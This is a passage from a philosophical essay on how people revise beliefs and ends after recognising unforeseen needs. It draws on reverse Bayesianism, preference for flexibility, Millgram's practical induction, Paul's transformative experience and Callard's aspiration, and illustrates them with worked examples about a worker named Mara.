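In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) proposes a more flexible rule. Suppose a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that tests have ruled one out. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8. He then removes the excluded variant and scales up the rest, giving 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, but C is now less likely relative to both. If the evidence rules out part of every possibility he had considered,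 Piermont's rule places almost no restrictions on his new beliefs.

This approach may suit Mara better than the nine-state table does. The outcome she called "rested at home" may have included isolation without her recognising it. She would then divide that outcome's probability of 0.7 into, say, 0.5 for being rested with enough company and 0.2 for being rested but isolated. The chance of being worn out at home would stay at 0.3. The home job would score 0.5 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.1 and the office job would stay at 0.6. She would still switch, but the new outcome would take all its probability from one old outcome instead of a share from each.

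Schipper shows that the rule can also appear to fail because an agent slightly doubts her original beliefs. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.9 to the view that two possibilities are equally likely, and 0.1 to the view that one is twice as likely as the other. She adopts whichever view has more weight, so she treats the two possibilities as equally likely. After a discovery, she can extend this view to the new possibilities in ten ways, each with a weight of 0.09. She sees only one way to extend the other view, so it keeps the full 0.1, and she adopts it even though she had previously thought it much less likely.

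This depends on her adopting a single view. If she took a weighted average of the views, as Cyert and DeGroot's agent does with utility functions, the old ratio would stay the same. But Schipper's broader worry is reasonable, because an agent who finds that her picture of the world was incomplete may have reason to doubt the probabilities she based on it, especially after an experience that changes how she sees her whole situation.

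### Tests with urns

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested the rule with 344 participants in Germany. The participants watched 20 draws from an urn in which 40% of the balls carried a prize of 80 tokens and 60% carried a prize of 190. They weren't told these proportions and had to estimate them. The researchers then showed them a second urn containing balls with a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. This reduced the true shares of the old prizes to 32% and 48%, and the participants estimated the shares again.

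In three of the four versions of the experiment, the researchers found no systematic change in the ratio between the two old estimates. In the fourth, 61 of 100 participants moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, but the average change was tiny. Average estimates for the old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points, which shows that participants had noticed the new balls. Only about a fifth kept their ratio exactly constant, so the rule describes the average much better than it describes individuals.

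The urn is an easy case for the rule because adding new balls clearly leaves the old ones in place. In a later version of the research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) also tested a harder case. They again found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contained parts of the old one. But when the old situation might have been replaced altogether, participants eventually abandoned their previous model, roughly as critics of the rule would expect a sensible person to do.

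Participants in the urn experiment also knew that 375 tokens were worth more than 190. They had to revise their probabilities but didn't have to find out how much they cared about an unfamiliar outcome, so the results are evidence about only half of what Mara has to do.

### Whether Mara's aims have changed

Mara can switch to the office without changing how she values the outcomes she had already considered. But the −2 for isolation is new, and the model doesn't show where it comes from. The table would be the same whether the −2 reflects an aim she already had, which now applies to something she hadn't considered, or a new concern for company for its own sake.

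To separate them, we would need to know how Mara would have rated isolation if somebody had mentioned it before she signed the contract. If she would have given it −2 straight away, she had the relevant aim all along. If she would have given it 0.8, becoming aware of isolation can't be the whole explanation. She must also have learned something about her tastes, or her tastes must have changed. It is too late to ask Mara, but her employer could ask the next person who applies to work at home.

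The answer also depends on how we describe her old outcomes. If "rested at home" already included isolation she hadn't recognised, the average value of that outcome has fallen from 1 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which looks like a change in how much she values rest. But if she took company for granted when she gave rest a value of 1, she was valuing rest with company, and that is still worth 1. This seems more likely for someone used to ordinary offices, who would have had little reason to think of rest and company separately.

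## How recognising a need revises ends

Mara's belief that she needs company doesn't determine what she should aim at. She could revise her ends in at least four ways, any of which might lead her to apply for the same office job.

She could keep her old aims and add a constraint. She still wants good pay, quiet and rest, but she rules out any job that would leave her with less than six hours of company a week, and chooses the best of the others. While she keeps this constraint, no pay rise will persuade her to accept less company than that, whereas if she were willing to trade company for pay, a large enough rise would persuade her to spend the whole week alone.

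She could also make a vague end specific. When she took the home job, she aimed for a pleasant working life but had little idea what that involved beyond not commuting. She now thinks a pleasant working life, for her, includes colleagues. Her end is still a pleasant working life, but different jobs now count as achieving it.

She may instead demote quiet from a final end to a means. She had thought she valued quiet for its own sake. After months of plentiful quiet, she notices that she values it when writing a difficult report and not at all when eating lunch. She wanted quiet so that she could concentrate, and an office with a door that shuts would do as well as an empty house.

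Or she might adopt company as a new final end. She would then still want to spend time with people even if the harmless pill had restored her sleep.

The differences would become clear if Mara found a good choir near her house. Singing two evenings a week might satisfy the constraint and let her keep the home job. But if she has decided that a pleasant working life must include colleagues, the choir won't help, because it isn't part of her working life.

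Most philosophers would agree that reasoning can show Mara that quiet was only a means, and that it can lead her to the constraint, at least if isolation would spoil something she already cares about. They disagree about whether reasoning can make an end more specific or give her a new one. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but not in having those ends.

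### Making an end specific

Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends, but Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two meanings of Aristotle's phrase "toward the end". A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm because it causes warmth. Other things are constituents of an end, meaning that having them counts as achieving some or all of it. A sleeping pill might help cause a pleasant working life for Mara, while lunch with her colleagues would be part of one. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought working out what an end consists of was partly an intellectual problem.

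Some ends are too vague to act on until somebody makes them more specific. Elijah Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) describes Aramis, a French transport project on which the government and its contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers were meant to enter a destination and travel straight there without stopping or changing. Nobody could ask a supplier to bid for a part until the designers had decided what that part was. Similarly, Mara can't apply for a pleasant working life until she decides what that would involve.

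Aurel Kolnai went further than Wiggins. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he thought all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because finding means is only theoretical reasoning. But he called the way people specify their ends "shot through with arbitrariness", in a passage that Millgram (1993) quotes in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*.

Sarah Broadie argued that a vague end doesn't entail a more specific one, which may explain Kolnai's doubts. Mara can't deduce from wanting a pleasant working life that she wants one with colleagues, and adding facts about offices doesn't help. She could deduce it by adding the premise that a pleasant working life includes colleagues, but then she would have to explain how she arrived at that premise.

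In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) treats specification, or refining an end, as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to finding means. The ends people start with needn't apply to every possible act, so there is room to refine them. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he considers how a person can avoid refining an end arbitrarily, given that her other ends are relevant and may conflict. His test is how well the refined end fits with her other ends.

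For example, Mara might at first want both quiet and company. A full-time job in a noisy office would give her company without quiet, while her present job gives her quiet without company. She then interprets "quiet" as "quiet while I am writing" and "company" as "people to have lunch with". These ends no longer conflict, since an office with peaceful mornings and a canteen would give her both. She has changed both ends, and neither has become a means to the other.

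Recognising a need sometimes leads a person to drop an end. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more attractive the more he learns about medicine.

Henry Sidgwick would have objected to Mara's compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, he held that people can resolve a conflict rationally only by appealing to a principle that is more general and better supported than the considerations in conflict. Richardson replies that general principles are often less certain than particular judgments. This seems right about Mara, who is probably surer that last Wednesday's lunch did her good than of any theory of the good life.

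Fit between ends is less useful for discovering a need. When Mara took the home job, checking her ends for conflicts would have turned up nothing, because company wasn't among them. Even now, she could remove the conflict by giving up on company. To see why she shouldn't, she has to take account of how badly she has been sleeping. Richardson's method can use that evidence, but she has to get it from elsewhere.

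### Treating ends as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that we should test our ends by acting on them. In *The Construction of Good*, he distinguishes what is satisfying from what is satisfactory, and compares this to the difference between saying that somebody has eaten a thing and saying that it is edible. In the first week, Mara could truthfully say that working at home satisfied her, because she was reporting a fact about the present. Calling it satisfactory would have meant predicting that it would go on serving her well once she had taken its consequences into account.

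In Dewey's view, people act from habit until something goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who gets a stomach ache after eating ice cream and discovers that she can't digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills or look for a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option, including whether the pills would have side effects, and chooses the lactose-free ice cream. Her aim has changed, and she now understands what she wants and why. If the new ice cream had tasted horrible, she would have had to reconsider.

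Mara's habits also failed, because the ones she had formed in offices left her alone at home. On Dewey's account, her new end is a guess that a job with colleagues will solve the problem and that she can live with its other effects. If she sleeps well but comes to dread the noise, she should revise that end.

This describes well what a sensible person does after recognising a need, though it is less clear when she should stop. Mara judges the office by whether she values the results, and she could then ask whether she ought to value them. Dewey accepts that all such judgments are provisional. According to Garver, Richardson holds that deliberation has no fixed stopping point and that the person deliberating decides when to end it.

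A bigger problem for unrecognised needs is that Dewey's inquiry usually begins with trouble. Sarah, the woman in Hunter's example who was short of protein, felt nothing unusual and had no troubled situation to settle. Dewey would have wanted her to investigate the effects of her diet anyway, but she had no particular reason to start. Mara could also have settled her situation by getting used to being alone, which would have ended the inquiry without meeting her need.

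### Learning what matters from experience

Millgram gives a different answer to Broadie. He imagines wanting an entertaining evening when a mime company called Mummenschanz is performing nearby. A friend tells him that they mime inanimate objects, but he still doesn't know whether he would be entertained. He can find out by going, or by asking someone who has. In the same way, Mara can learn from experience whether a pleasant working life includes colleagues.

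He thinks that experience can also give people ends they didn't have before, even vaguely. His example is Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after plants in offices. She decided to try to save a tree that had lost almost all its leaves, because replacing it would be expensive. She pruned it, cleaned off the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and the tree recovered. Michelle found this thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and that her next job would involve caring for them.

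Millgram calls this practical induction. Like ordinary induction, it draws a general conclusion from particular cases, but it starts from judgments that particular things were worth doing and concludes that things of that kind are worth doing. In *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's 1997 book, Buckareff gives the example of a drinker who has found each pint of Guinness worth drinking and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Michelle can therefore give reasons for her new end, unlike the factory manager in Cohen and Axelrod's model, who grows fond of production work without knowing why.

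Pleasure is often the evidence for these judgments. By pleasure, Millgram means the feeling that things are going well and that we don't have to force ourselves to continue, which we may notice only afterwards. He compares it to the conviction a person has when she opens the fridge and sees milk. She doesn't infer from her other beliefs that the milk is there, although she could be mistaken. In his view, pleasure is a similar judgment that what we are experiencing is desirable, and it can also be mistaken, as it is for a drug addict.

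Displeasure can be evidence too. A woman whom Millgram calls Pat worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, then found things to hate about it, quarrelled with the boss and lost the job. Each job was shorter than the last. She was crying constantly, but for a long time she didn't know what was making her miserable. Finally, on the first day of a new job, she quit before taking an order. She went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings.

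Mara's cheerful evenings after the weekly meeting are evidence of the same kind, and she has to treat them as carefully as any other evidence. The meetings also got her out of the house, so she might have been enjoying the journey rather than the company. Even a sound practical induction shows only that something is worth pursuing, so to conclude that she needs company, Mara also has to consider the bad nights.

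### The instrumentalist reply

An instrumentalist can accept all the facts about Michelle and still deny that she acquired a new end. Perhaps she always wanted pleasure, learned by ordinary induction that reviving trees gave it to her, and so decided to revive more of them. Buckareff supports this reply with Gilbert Harman's principle that we should prefer to explain a conclusion by theoretical reasoning whenever such reasoning is enough to reach it.

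Millgram answers that Michelle wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending them. He compares the instrumentalist to someone who thinks the goal of an inquiry is to feel convinced. People usually do end up more convinced, but they were trying to find out what was true. A man who knows that he can't help believing sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases would soon stop finding them convincing if he sought them out just to acquire convictions. Millgram argues that pleasures become hollow in the same way for people who pursue them without caring whether they indicate anything worthwhile. Michelle can examine her reasons for tending trees without losing interest in the trees.

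The instrumentalist might say instead that Michelle had always wanted something else, such as absorbing work. Millgram objects that such background desires are too easy to invent, which is also a problem for Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes. If someone wants a blender, then a food processor and then expensive spices, the instrumentalist can say that this person wanted excitement in the kitchen all along. The supposed desire becomes more general each time the person changes his mind and may end up as a desire for happiness, which can't guide him until he works out what his happiness would consist of.

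Millgram argues that people often take up activities so unfamiliar that they don't yet have suitable desires for them. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he contrasts people with migrating birds. A bird can manage with a desire to fly south that appears when winter is coming, but a chemist who becomes a factory organiser has to find out what matters in the new job. Buckareff isn't sure that this defeats the instrumentalist, since at least some conclusions of practical induction look like predictions, which we reach by theoretical reasoning.

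Millgram's comparison with conviction is a good answer to anyone who thinks Michelle was aiming at pleasure, but it is less effective against an instrumentalist who adopts Fehige's account of ends. For Fehige, a thing is dear to someone if fully representing it to herself would please her. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking about a dripping tap, because the thought of them being happy would please him. Fehige suggests refining the test to deal with drugs, bad moods and things that please us only as means.

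On this account, pleasure helps determine what Michelle's ends are, but she doesn't have to aim at it. An instrumentalist can therefore say that reviving plants mattered to her before she had saved one, and that she lacked only a vivid idea of what it was like. Her unfamiliarity with the activity doesn't rule this out, since she could be disposed to enjoy something she had never heard of. Similarly, company could have been among Mara's ends when she signed the contract, even though she didn't take it into account.

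If fully imagining months of solitude would have put Mara off the home job, the instrumentalist has the better explanation. But she might have been unable to imagine them properly without living through them. Michelle may also have had to save a tree before she could care about saving trees. If so, saying that she had this end all along adds little to saying that she could acquire it.

### Choosing what to desire

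In *Practical Induction*, Millgram also attacks the idea that a desire can give someone a reason to act without depending on any further fact. If it could, he argues, people could rationally desire whatever they liked, whenever they liked. He thinks this is impossible in principle. Even if a pill could produce an apparent desire on demand, acting on that desire would be irrational, so it wouldn't be a real one.

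Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, replies that we can't tell whether it would be irrational until we know what the pill produces. If it produces a real desire, the person has a reason to act on it. If it doesn't, the pill has failed, but people might still have other ways to change their desires. Shemmer regards desiring at will as another kind of action open to a rational person, and thinks our rationality helps to explain why we don't do it more often.

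Some instrumentalists count only certain desires as reasons. Richard Brandt, for instance, counted only those that a person would keep if she had full information. Shemmer argues that this doesn't concede Millgram's point, even though the facts now determine which desires matter. In Shemmer's example, someone wants to go to the beach and would still want to if she knew that the weather was good. On Brandt's view, she has a reason to go. But the good weather isn't enough by itself to give her that reason, because she could know about it and prefer to stay at home.

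If Shemmer is right, an instrumentalist can explain how Mara acquires a new final end without claiming she already had it. She might decide to value company for its own sake because she expects to sleep better if she does. Shemmer contrasts this view with the more familiar kind of instrumentalism, which allows people to discover their real goals but not to change them rationally.

Few people could probably do this just by deciding to. Mara would more likely have to spend time with her colleagues and see whether she grew to like it, which is closer to what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Millgram's account fits that process better because it explains what Mara is learning and how she could be wrong. If her enjoyment is evidence that company is worth having, later evidence can count against that conclusion, whereas for a simple instrumentalist her desire is a reason even if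 there is nothing good about its object. Brandt could allow for some mistakes, but only where more information would remove the desire.

### Admitting a need and doing nothing

A person can recognise a need without revising any of their ends. Suppose Tom has a bad knee, and his doctor tells him that he needs to exercise it every day or he will have trouble walking in a few years. He believes her and can explain the reasons accurately to his friends, but six months later he hasn't done any exercises.

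Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe deliberation as practical in two senses, because it is about action and because it directly moves people to act. Tom's thoughts about his knee are practical only in the first sense. This would not surprise philosophers who follow David Hume. They think beliefs and desires are separate, so a belief about what his knee requires can't move Tom unless he also has a suitable desire.

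Others hold that certain judgments must motivate anyone who is rational. In Michael Smith's version, a person who judges that it is right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even this may be too strong. In any case, Tom can think that he needs to exercise without thinking that it would be right to do so, all things considered. He may have decided that free evenings now are worth a stiff knee in old age, which could be unwise but isn't contradictory.

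He would have less excuse if the need depended on one of his goals. If he were training for a marathon and knew he couldn't run it without the exercises, it would be inconsistent to keep the goal and refuse to do them. If he still refused, he could be consistent only by giving up the marathon, much as Hunter's football coach gave up coaching.

Suppose Tom does think he ought to exercise, and even wants to, but always wants to watch television more. Describing this as a contest between desires may leave out commitment, since a person can be committed to something other than what he most wants at the moment. On one account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Bratman, intentions limit what we are willing to reconsider. Tom has no such intention, so he decides afresh every evening and chooses television.

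Dewey thought that people who neglect the means to an end don't take the end seriously, like someone who claims to be devoted to painting but has contempt for brushes and canvas. On this view, a healthy knee isn't really one of Tom's ends. That seems too harsh if he is exhausted or depressed, since he might care a great deal and still be unable to begin. By Fehige's test, the knee could be dear to him if vividly imagining being unable to walk to the shops would distress him, in which case he would be failing to look after something that matters to him.

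Tom also has only his doctor's word for what the exercises would do. Millgram thinks people can learn what matters from testimony, and Tom has no reason to doubt his doctor. But the thirsty rats often had to taste a drink before they would work for it, and a week in which the exercises eased his pain might likewise motivate Tom more than another appointment would.

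## Choosing before the need is known

Tom's doctor could tell him exactly what his knee required, but some people worry that they need something they can't yet name. Suppose Mara had felt this worry before she took the home job. She had been wrong about herself in the past, and she suspected that working alone would reveal something else she needed. She didn't know what it was, so she couldn't look for a job that provided it.

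### Paying for flexibility

She could at least avoid committing herself. Suppose her employer offers two contracts for the home job. The binding one is worth 10 to her. The flexible one lets her leave whenever she likes but pays less, so it is worth 9. She thinks there is a probability p that a need will emerge which the job doesn't meet. If that happens, she loses 4 under the binding contract and nothing under the flexible one.

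EU(binding) = 10 − 4p

EU(flexible) = 9

The flexible contract is better if 4p is more than 1, or p is greater than 0.25. If leaving would spare her only half the loss, the flexible contract would be worth 9 − 2p and would be better only if p were greater than 0.5.

Mara can make this calculation without knowing what the need is, but she has to know that leaving would help. A contract that let her switch between morning and evening shifts would also be flexible, but it wouldn't help her if she turned out to need company.

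The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the general theory. He considered people who first choose a menu and later choose one thing from it. Someone who knew her future tastes would value a menu of steak and salad exactly as much as the better of the two. But suppose she has an even chance of being in the mood for either, and the right dish is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. Each dish alone is then worth 7 on average, while a menu with both is worth 10. Kreps's formula is

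V(menu) = Σ P(s) × (utility of the best item on the menu, given s), summed over the tastes s she might have.

The formula applies only if her ranking of menus is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions. She must never rank a menu lower because it has more options. And if adding soup to a menu with only steak gains her nothing, adding it to a menu with steak and salad must also gain her nothing.

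Kreps showed that someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She doesn't need to be able to list those tastes, so economists have used the theory for needs and circumstances that people can't foresee. For example, in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, Nehring (1999) treats this uncertainty as a sign that the agent expects contingencies she hasn't foreseen.

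However, a preference for flexibility reveals little about the reasons for it. If Mara gives up 1 for the right to leave, she may expect a 0.25 chance of losing 4 or a 0.1 chance of losing 10. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard versions of the theory can't separate tastes from beliefs about them in such cases, and separates them by letting the choice of menu depend on facts that an observer can check. Mara may also have no definite probabilities in mind. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that extreme pessimism about one's future tastes can produce the same preference for larger menus. A pessimistic Mara would compare the worst cases, 6 and 9, and take the flexible contract even if p were tiny.

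An observer can learn more by comparing what people pay for in advance with what they later choose. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) use this comparison to identify agents who completely overlooked some of the tastes they turn out to have. If Mara would pay nothing for the right to leave, but uses it soon after her employer gives it to her, she probably overlooked something. Her choices wouldn't show whether she overlooked a need or a whim.

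### When nobody can describe the need

In Karni and Vierø's original theory of reverse Bayesianism, Mara never expects to discover anything, however often she has been surprised. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding an outcome that means "none of the above". With two jobs and the outcomes "rested" and "worn out", this third outcome makes 3² = 9 states. Mara can describe four of them fully. In the other five, at least one job leads to something she hasn't thought of. She gives these states probabilities too, and gives the unnamed outcome a utility, which is low if the unknown frightens her and high if it excites her.

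Suppose being rested is worth 1 and being worn out is worth 0. The office is familiar, so Mara gives it a 0.6 chance of leaving her rested and no chance of surprising her. She gives the home job a 0.56 chance of leaving her rested, a 0.24 chance of leaving her worn out, and a 0.2 chance of leading to something she can't describe. If u is the utility of the unknown,

EU(home) = 0.56 + 0.2u

EU(office) = 0.6

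She should work at home only if u is more than 0.2, so she could choose to stay in the office even if she didn't dread the unknown.

Karni and Vierø's example is a voyage from Spain to India. The sailor knows the route round the Cape of Good Hope, and expects either to arrive safely or to drown. Sailing west might instead lead to something unknown. He should take the familiar route if he values arriving safely more than the unknown and thinks drowning is at least as likely on the western voyage as on the Cape voyage.

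It is hard to measure the utility of something nobody can describe. Economists infer utilities from choices, including choices between bets that somebody must be able to settle. Nobody can give Mara "something you have never thought of" if nothing new turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets to award the unknown outcome only in states where a new outcome appears.

The theory allows Mara to expect either fewer or more surprises after a discovery. When explorers found an unknown part of the Earth, there was less left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions. After learning that she needs company, Mara might feel that she finally understands herself, or she might wonder what else she has missed.

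Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines a more definite rule, which statisticians developed for problems such as predicting whether the next animal they catch will belong to a new species:

P(the next thing is new) = (α × number of new things so far + θ) / (T + θ)

T is the number of observations so far. A higher θ means she expected more novelty at the start, and a higher α means past surprises more strongly increase her expectation of further ones. Schipper shows what conditions a person's choices must meet if her beliefs follow this rule.

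Suppose Mara has had six jobs and asks what turned out to matter most about each. In four of them it was something that hadn't come up before. If θ is 1 and α is 0, the chance that her next job will reveal something new is 1/7, or about 0.14. If α is 0.5, the chance is 3/7, or about 0.43. If she would lose 4 under the binding contract whenever the job revealed something new, she should sign it in the first case and refuse it in the second. But the rule assumes that every observation arises in much the same way. Six office jobs may be a poor guide to her first job at home, which seems more likely to surprise her than a seventh office job would.

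Mara might also seek out surprises to learn from them. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents who are wrong about what causes what. In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding them. The number of cobras rises, so the governor finds out that he was wrong. In another, a tribe prays before dawn in the belief that the sun won't rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise seems to confirm their belief.

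The agents in both examples are certain that their picture of the world is complete. Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent who suspects that hers is not. She gives each action a probability, ξ, of producing something she can't explain, and she gives the experience of learning something unforeseeable a value, v*:

value of an action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value, now and later, if it doesn't surprise her)

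Suppose v* is 50 and Mara is sure that staying at home is worth 60 and won't surprise her. Renting a desk in a shared office has an even chance of surprising her, and is otherwise worth 40. Its value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45, so she stays at home. If her bad nights reduced the value of home to 42, she would rent the desk. Halpern and colleagues note that an unpromising but possibly revealing action becomes attractive only when none of the options the agent already understands is worth much. This fits Mara, who started to wonder what was wrong only when she was sleeping badly. It is less useful for the tribe, who would first have to think that skipping the prayer might surprise them. The people with the most to learn may be those who set ξ close to zero.

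### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people have no reasonable way to arrive at utilities like these in some of their most important choices. Her main example is having a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a first child is transformative in both ways.

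Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but until she leaves she doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or terrifying, or how intense the feeling will be. Paul argues that someone without children is in the same position before becoming a parent. If she decides by asking what parenthood would be like for her, she needs at least a rough idea of how good it would be. She can't have one, so she can't calculate an expected utility. The choice to remain childless has the same problem if she makes it by comparing the two lives.

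Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, but Paul thinks these don't help someone who doesn't know what an outcome would be like. Under the maximin rule, for instance, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner could use it to order steak instead of an unfamiliar fish dish, because she knows roughly what bad fish is like. But someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything similar, can't say how bad the worst outcome of trying it would be. Paul denies that guessing correctly would make her choice rational.

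The argument applies only to people who decide by imagining what an outcome will be like for them, and Paul sets moral considerations aside. It applies less clearly to Mara, who had spent quiet days alone and could partly judge from those, though months of solitude might differ in kind from a quiet day. A new parent might have the opposite surprise and discover a need for time alone that she had never noticed while it was easy to get.

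### Replies to Paul

Some scholars think that other people's testimony is enough, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Paul answers that being told Vegemite resembles Marmite doesn't help if you have never tasted Marmite, and that looking after other people's children is too different from having your own. She may be right that testimony can't convey what an experience is like, but a person choosing needs to know how good it will be, which is a different question. Most people who have never broken a leg know that it would be bad. Parenthood is harder to judge because parents' reports differ, and a childless person doesn't know which parents she would resemble.

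Richard Pettigrew responds by treating this as ordinary uncertainty. According to Randell's *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (2023), Pettigrew lists the utilities a person might come to assign to an outcome and bases their probabilities on evidence such as testimony and statistics. Suppose someone values a childless life at 5. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance she would value parenthood at 9 and a 0.4 chance she would value it at 2. Parenthood is then worth 6.2 on average. Cyert and DeGroot's agent handled uncertainty about her own tastes in the same way.

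*Rational preference in transformative experiences* describes a further objection from Paul, that decision theory, once modified to handle these choices, leads people to choose in a way that is in tension with their authenticity. The prospective parent would be relying on statistics about strangers instead of her own sense of how she wants to live. That may be a real drawback, but it concerns whether the decision is fully hers and does little to undermine Pettigrew's claim that she can decide rationally.

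Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept more of Paul's argument. They agree that the prospective parent lacks something more basic than probabilities, because she can't even list the possible experiences. A new parent might discover, for instance, a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well. They deny that this makes rational choice impossible. She can include a catch-all for whatever she has failed to think of, and ask how a more aware version of herself would value it. In the simplest case,

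current value of an outcome = Σ P(v⁺) × (its value according to v⁺), summed over the value functions v⁺ she might have once she is more aware.

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.3 chance that her more aware self would value the unnamed outcome of the home job at −2, and a 0.7 chance that she would value it at 0.8. She should now value it at 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.04. Substituting this for u in the earlier calculation gives the home job 0.552, slightly less than the office's 0.6.

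To estimate these figures, Mara could ask people who already work at home, or think about how surprises have turned out in similar decisions. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, developed for environmental policy, to assume that unexpected things are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson suggest more specific expectations. For example, someone changing career might expect surprises that are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson regard putting a value on a general attitude to the unknown, as Karni and Vierø do, as a last resort. This seems right when the agent has relevant experience, though an agent with none may have little else to use.

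The formula works only if Mara defers to a self who is more aware and whose judgement hasn't got worse. The simple version also requires that her probabilities for events stay the same and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with. A year alone might teach her what solitude is like and also make her afraid of people. Steele and Stefánsson say she should consider only the enlightened versions of her future self. But she has to decide now which changes would count as enlightenment, and the answer may depend on the need she can't yet identify.

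### Weighing past, present and future selves

Even someone who could predict her future values exactly would still have to decide how much weight to give them. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job in conservation. She currently values self-direction nearly as much as conformity, so the conservation job suits her and police work would frustrate her. But she knows people tend to adopt values that fit their work. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

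Pettigrew proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves as a group, give each a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose her present self values conservation at 7 and police work at 3. If she became a police officer, her future self would value police work at 8. If she chose conservation, her values would stay as they are. With a weight of w on her present self and 1 − w on her future self,

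conservation = 7

police = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

She should join the police only if w is less than 0.2. With equal weights, police work scores 5.5 and she should choose conservation.

The choice therefore depends heavily on the weights, which are harder to set when past selves are included. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. On the day the university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their band. If her past selves have any weight, they give her a reason to join the band, which many people would find odd.

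The selves' utilities also have to be on a common scale, as the possible utility functions did in Cyert and DeGroot's theory. Pettigrew measures utilities with lotteries, as in the example of the holiday in Bangkok. Randell objects that this method assumes a chance is valuable only for the outcome it might bring, whereas mountaineers value climbing partly because it is risky. Randell thinks some transformative choices are similar. For example, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and may later be proud of having avoided it. This is a problem for choices that people value partly for their risk, but Aneri could probably still compare her two jobs.

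Unrecognised needs pose a more serious difficulty, because the method counts only what at least one of the agent's selves values. If Mara had grown used to being alone and stopped wanting company, neither her present nor her future self would have valued it. Her need for company would then add nothing to the total, even if isolation was harming her.

### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

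Some people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But Giang would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending more time with her would change his values in this way.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration in her 2018 book of the same name. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't be acting out of love for the music, because she doesn't love it yet. If she only wanted a good grade, she would have no reason to keep listening after the exam. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines something she can already appreciate, such as her teacher's approval, with the value of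 the music, which she grasps only dimly and expects to understand better. When she is bored at a concert, she takes it as a sign that she still has something to learn.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something she already understands, such as money. Aspiration also differs from Millgram's practical induction. Michelle discovered that she liked reviving plants after she happened to save a tree, whereas the music student sets out to acquire a value before having the experience that would support it.

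This offers another answer to Paul. People usually learn what parenthood involves gradually. They spend time with other people's children, imagine having their own, and go on learning to be parents long after the birth. At each stage they know enough to take the next step, without having to judge the value of parenthood as a whole at the start. The answer is weaker when someone has to choose suddenly, for example if Mara has to decide by the end of the week whether to accept a job in another country.

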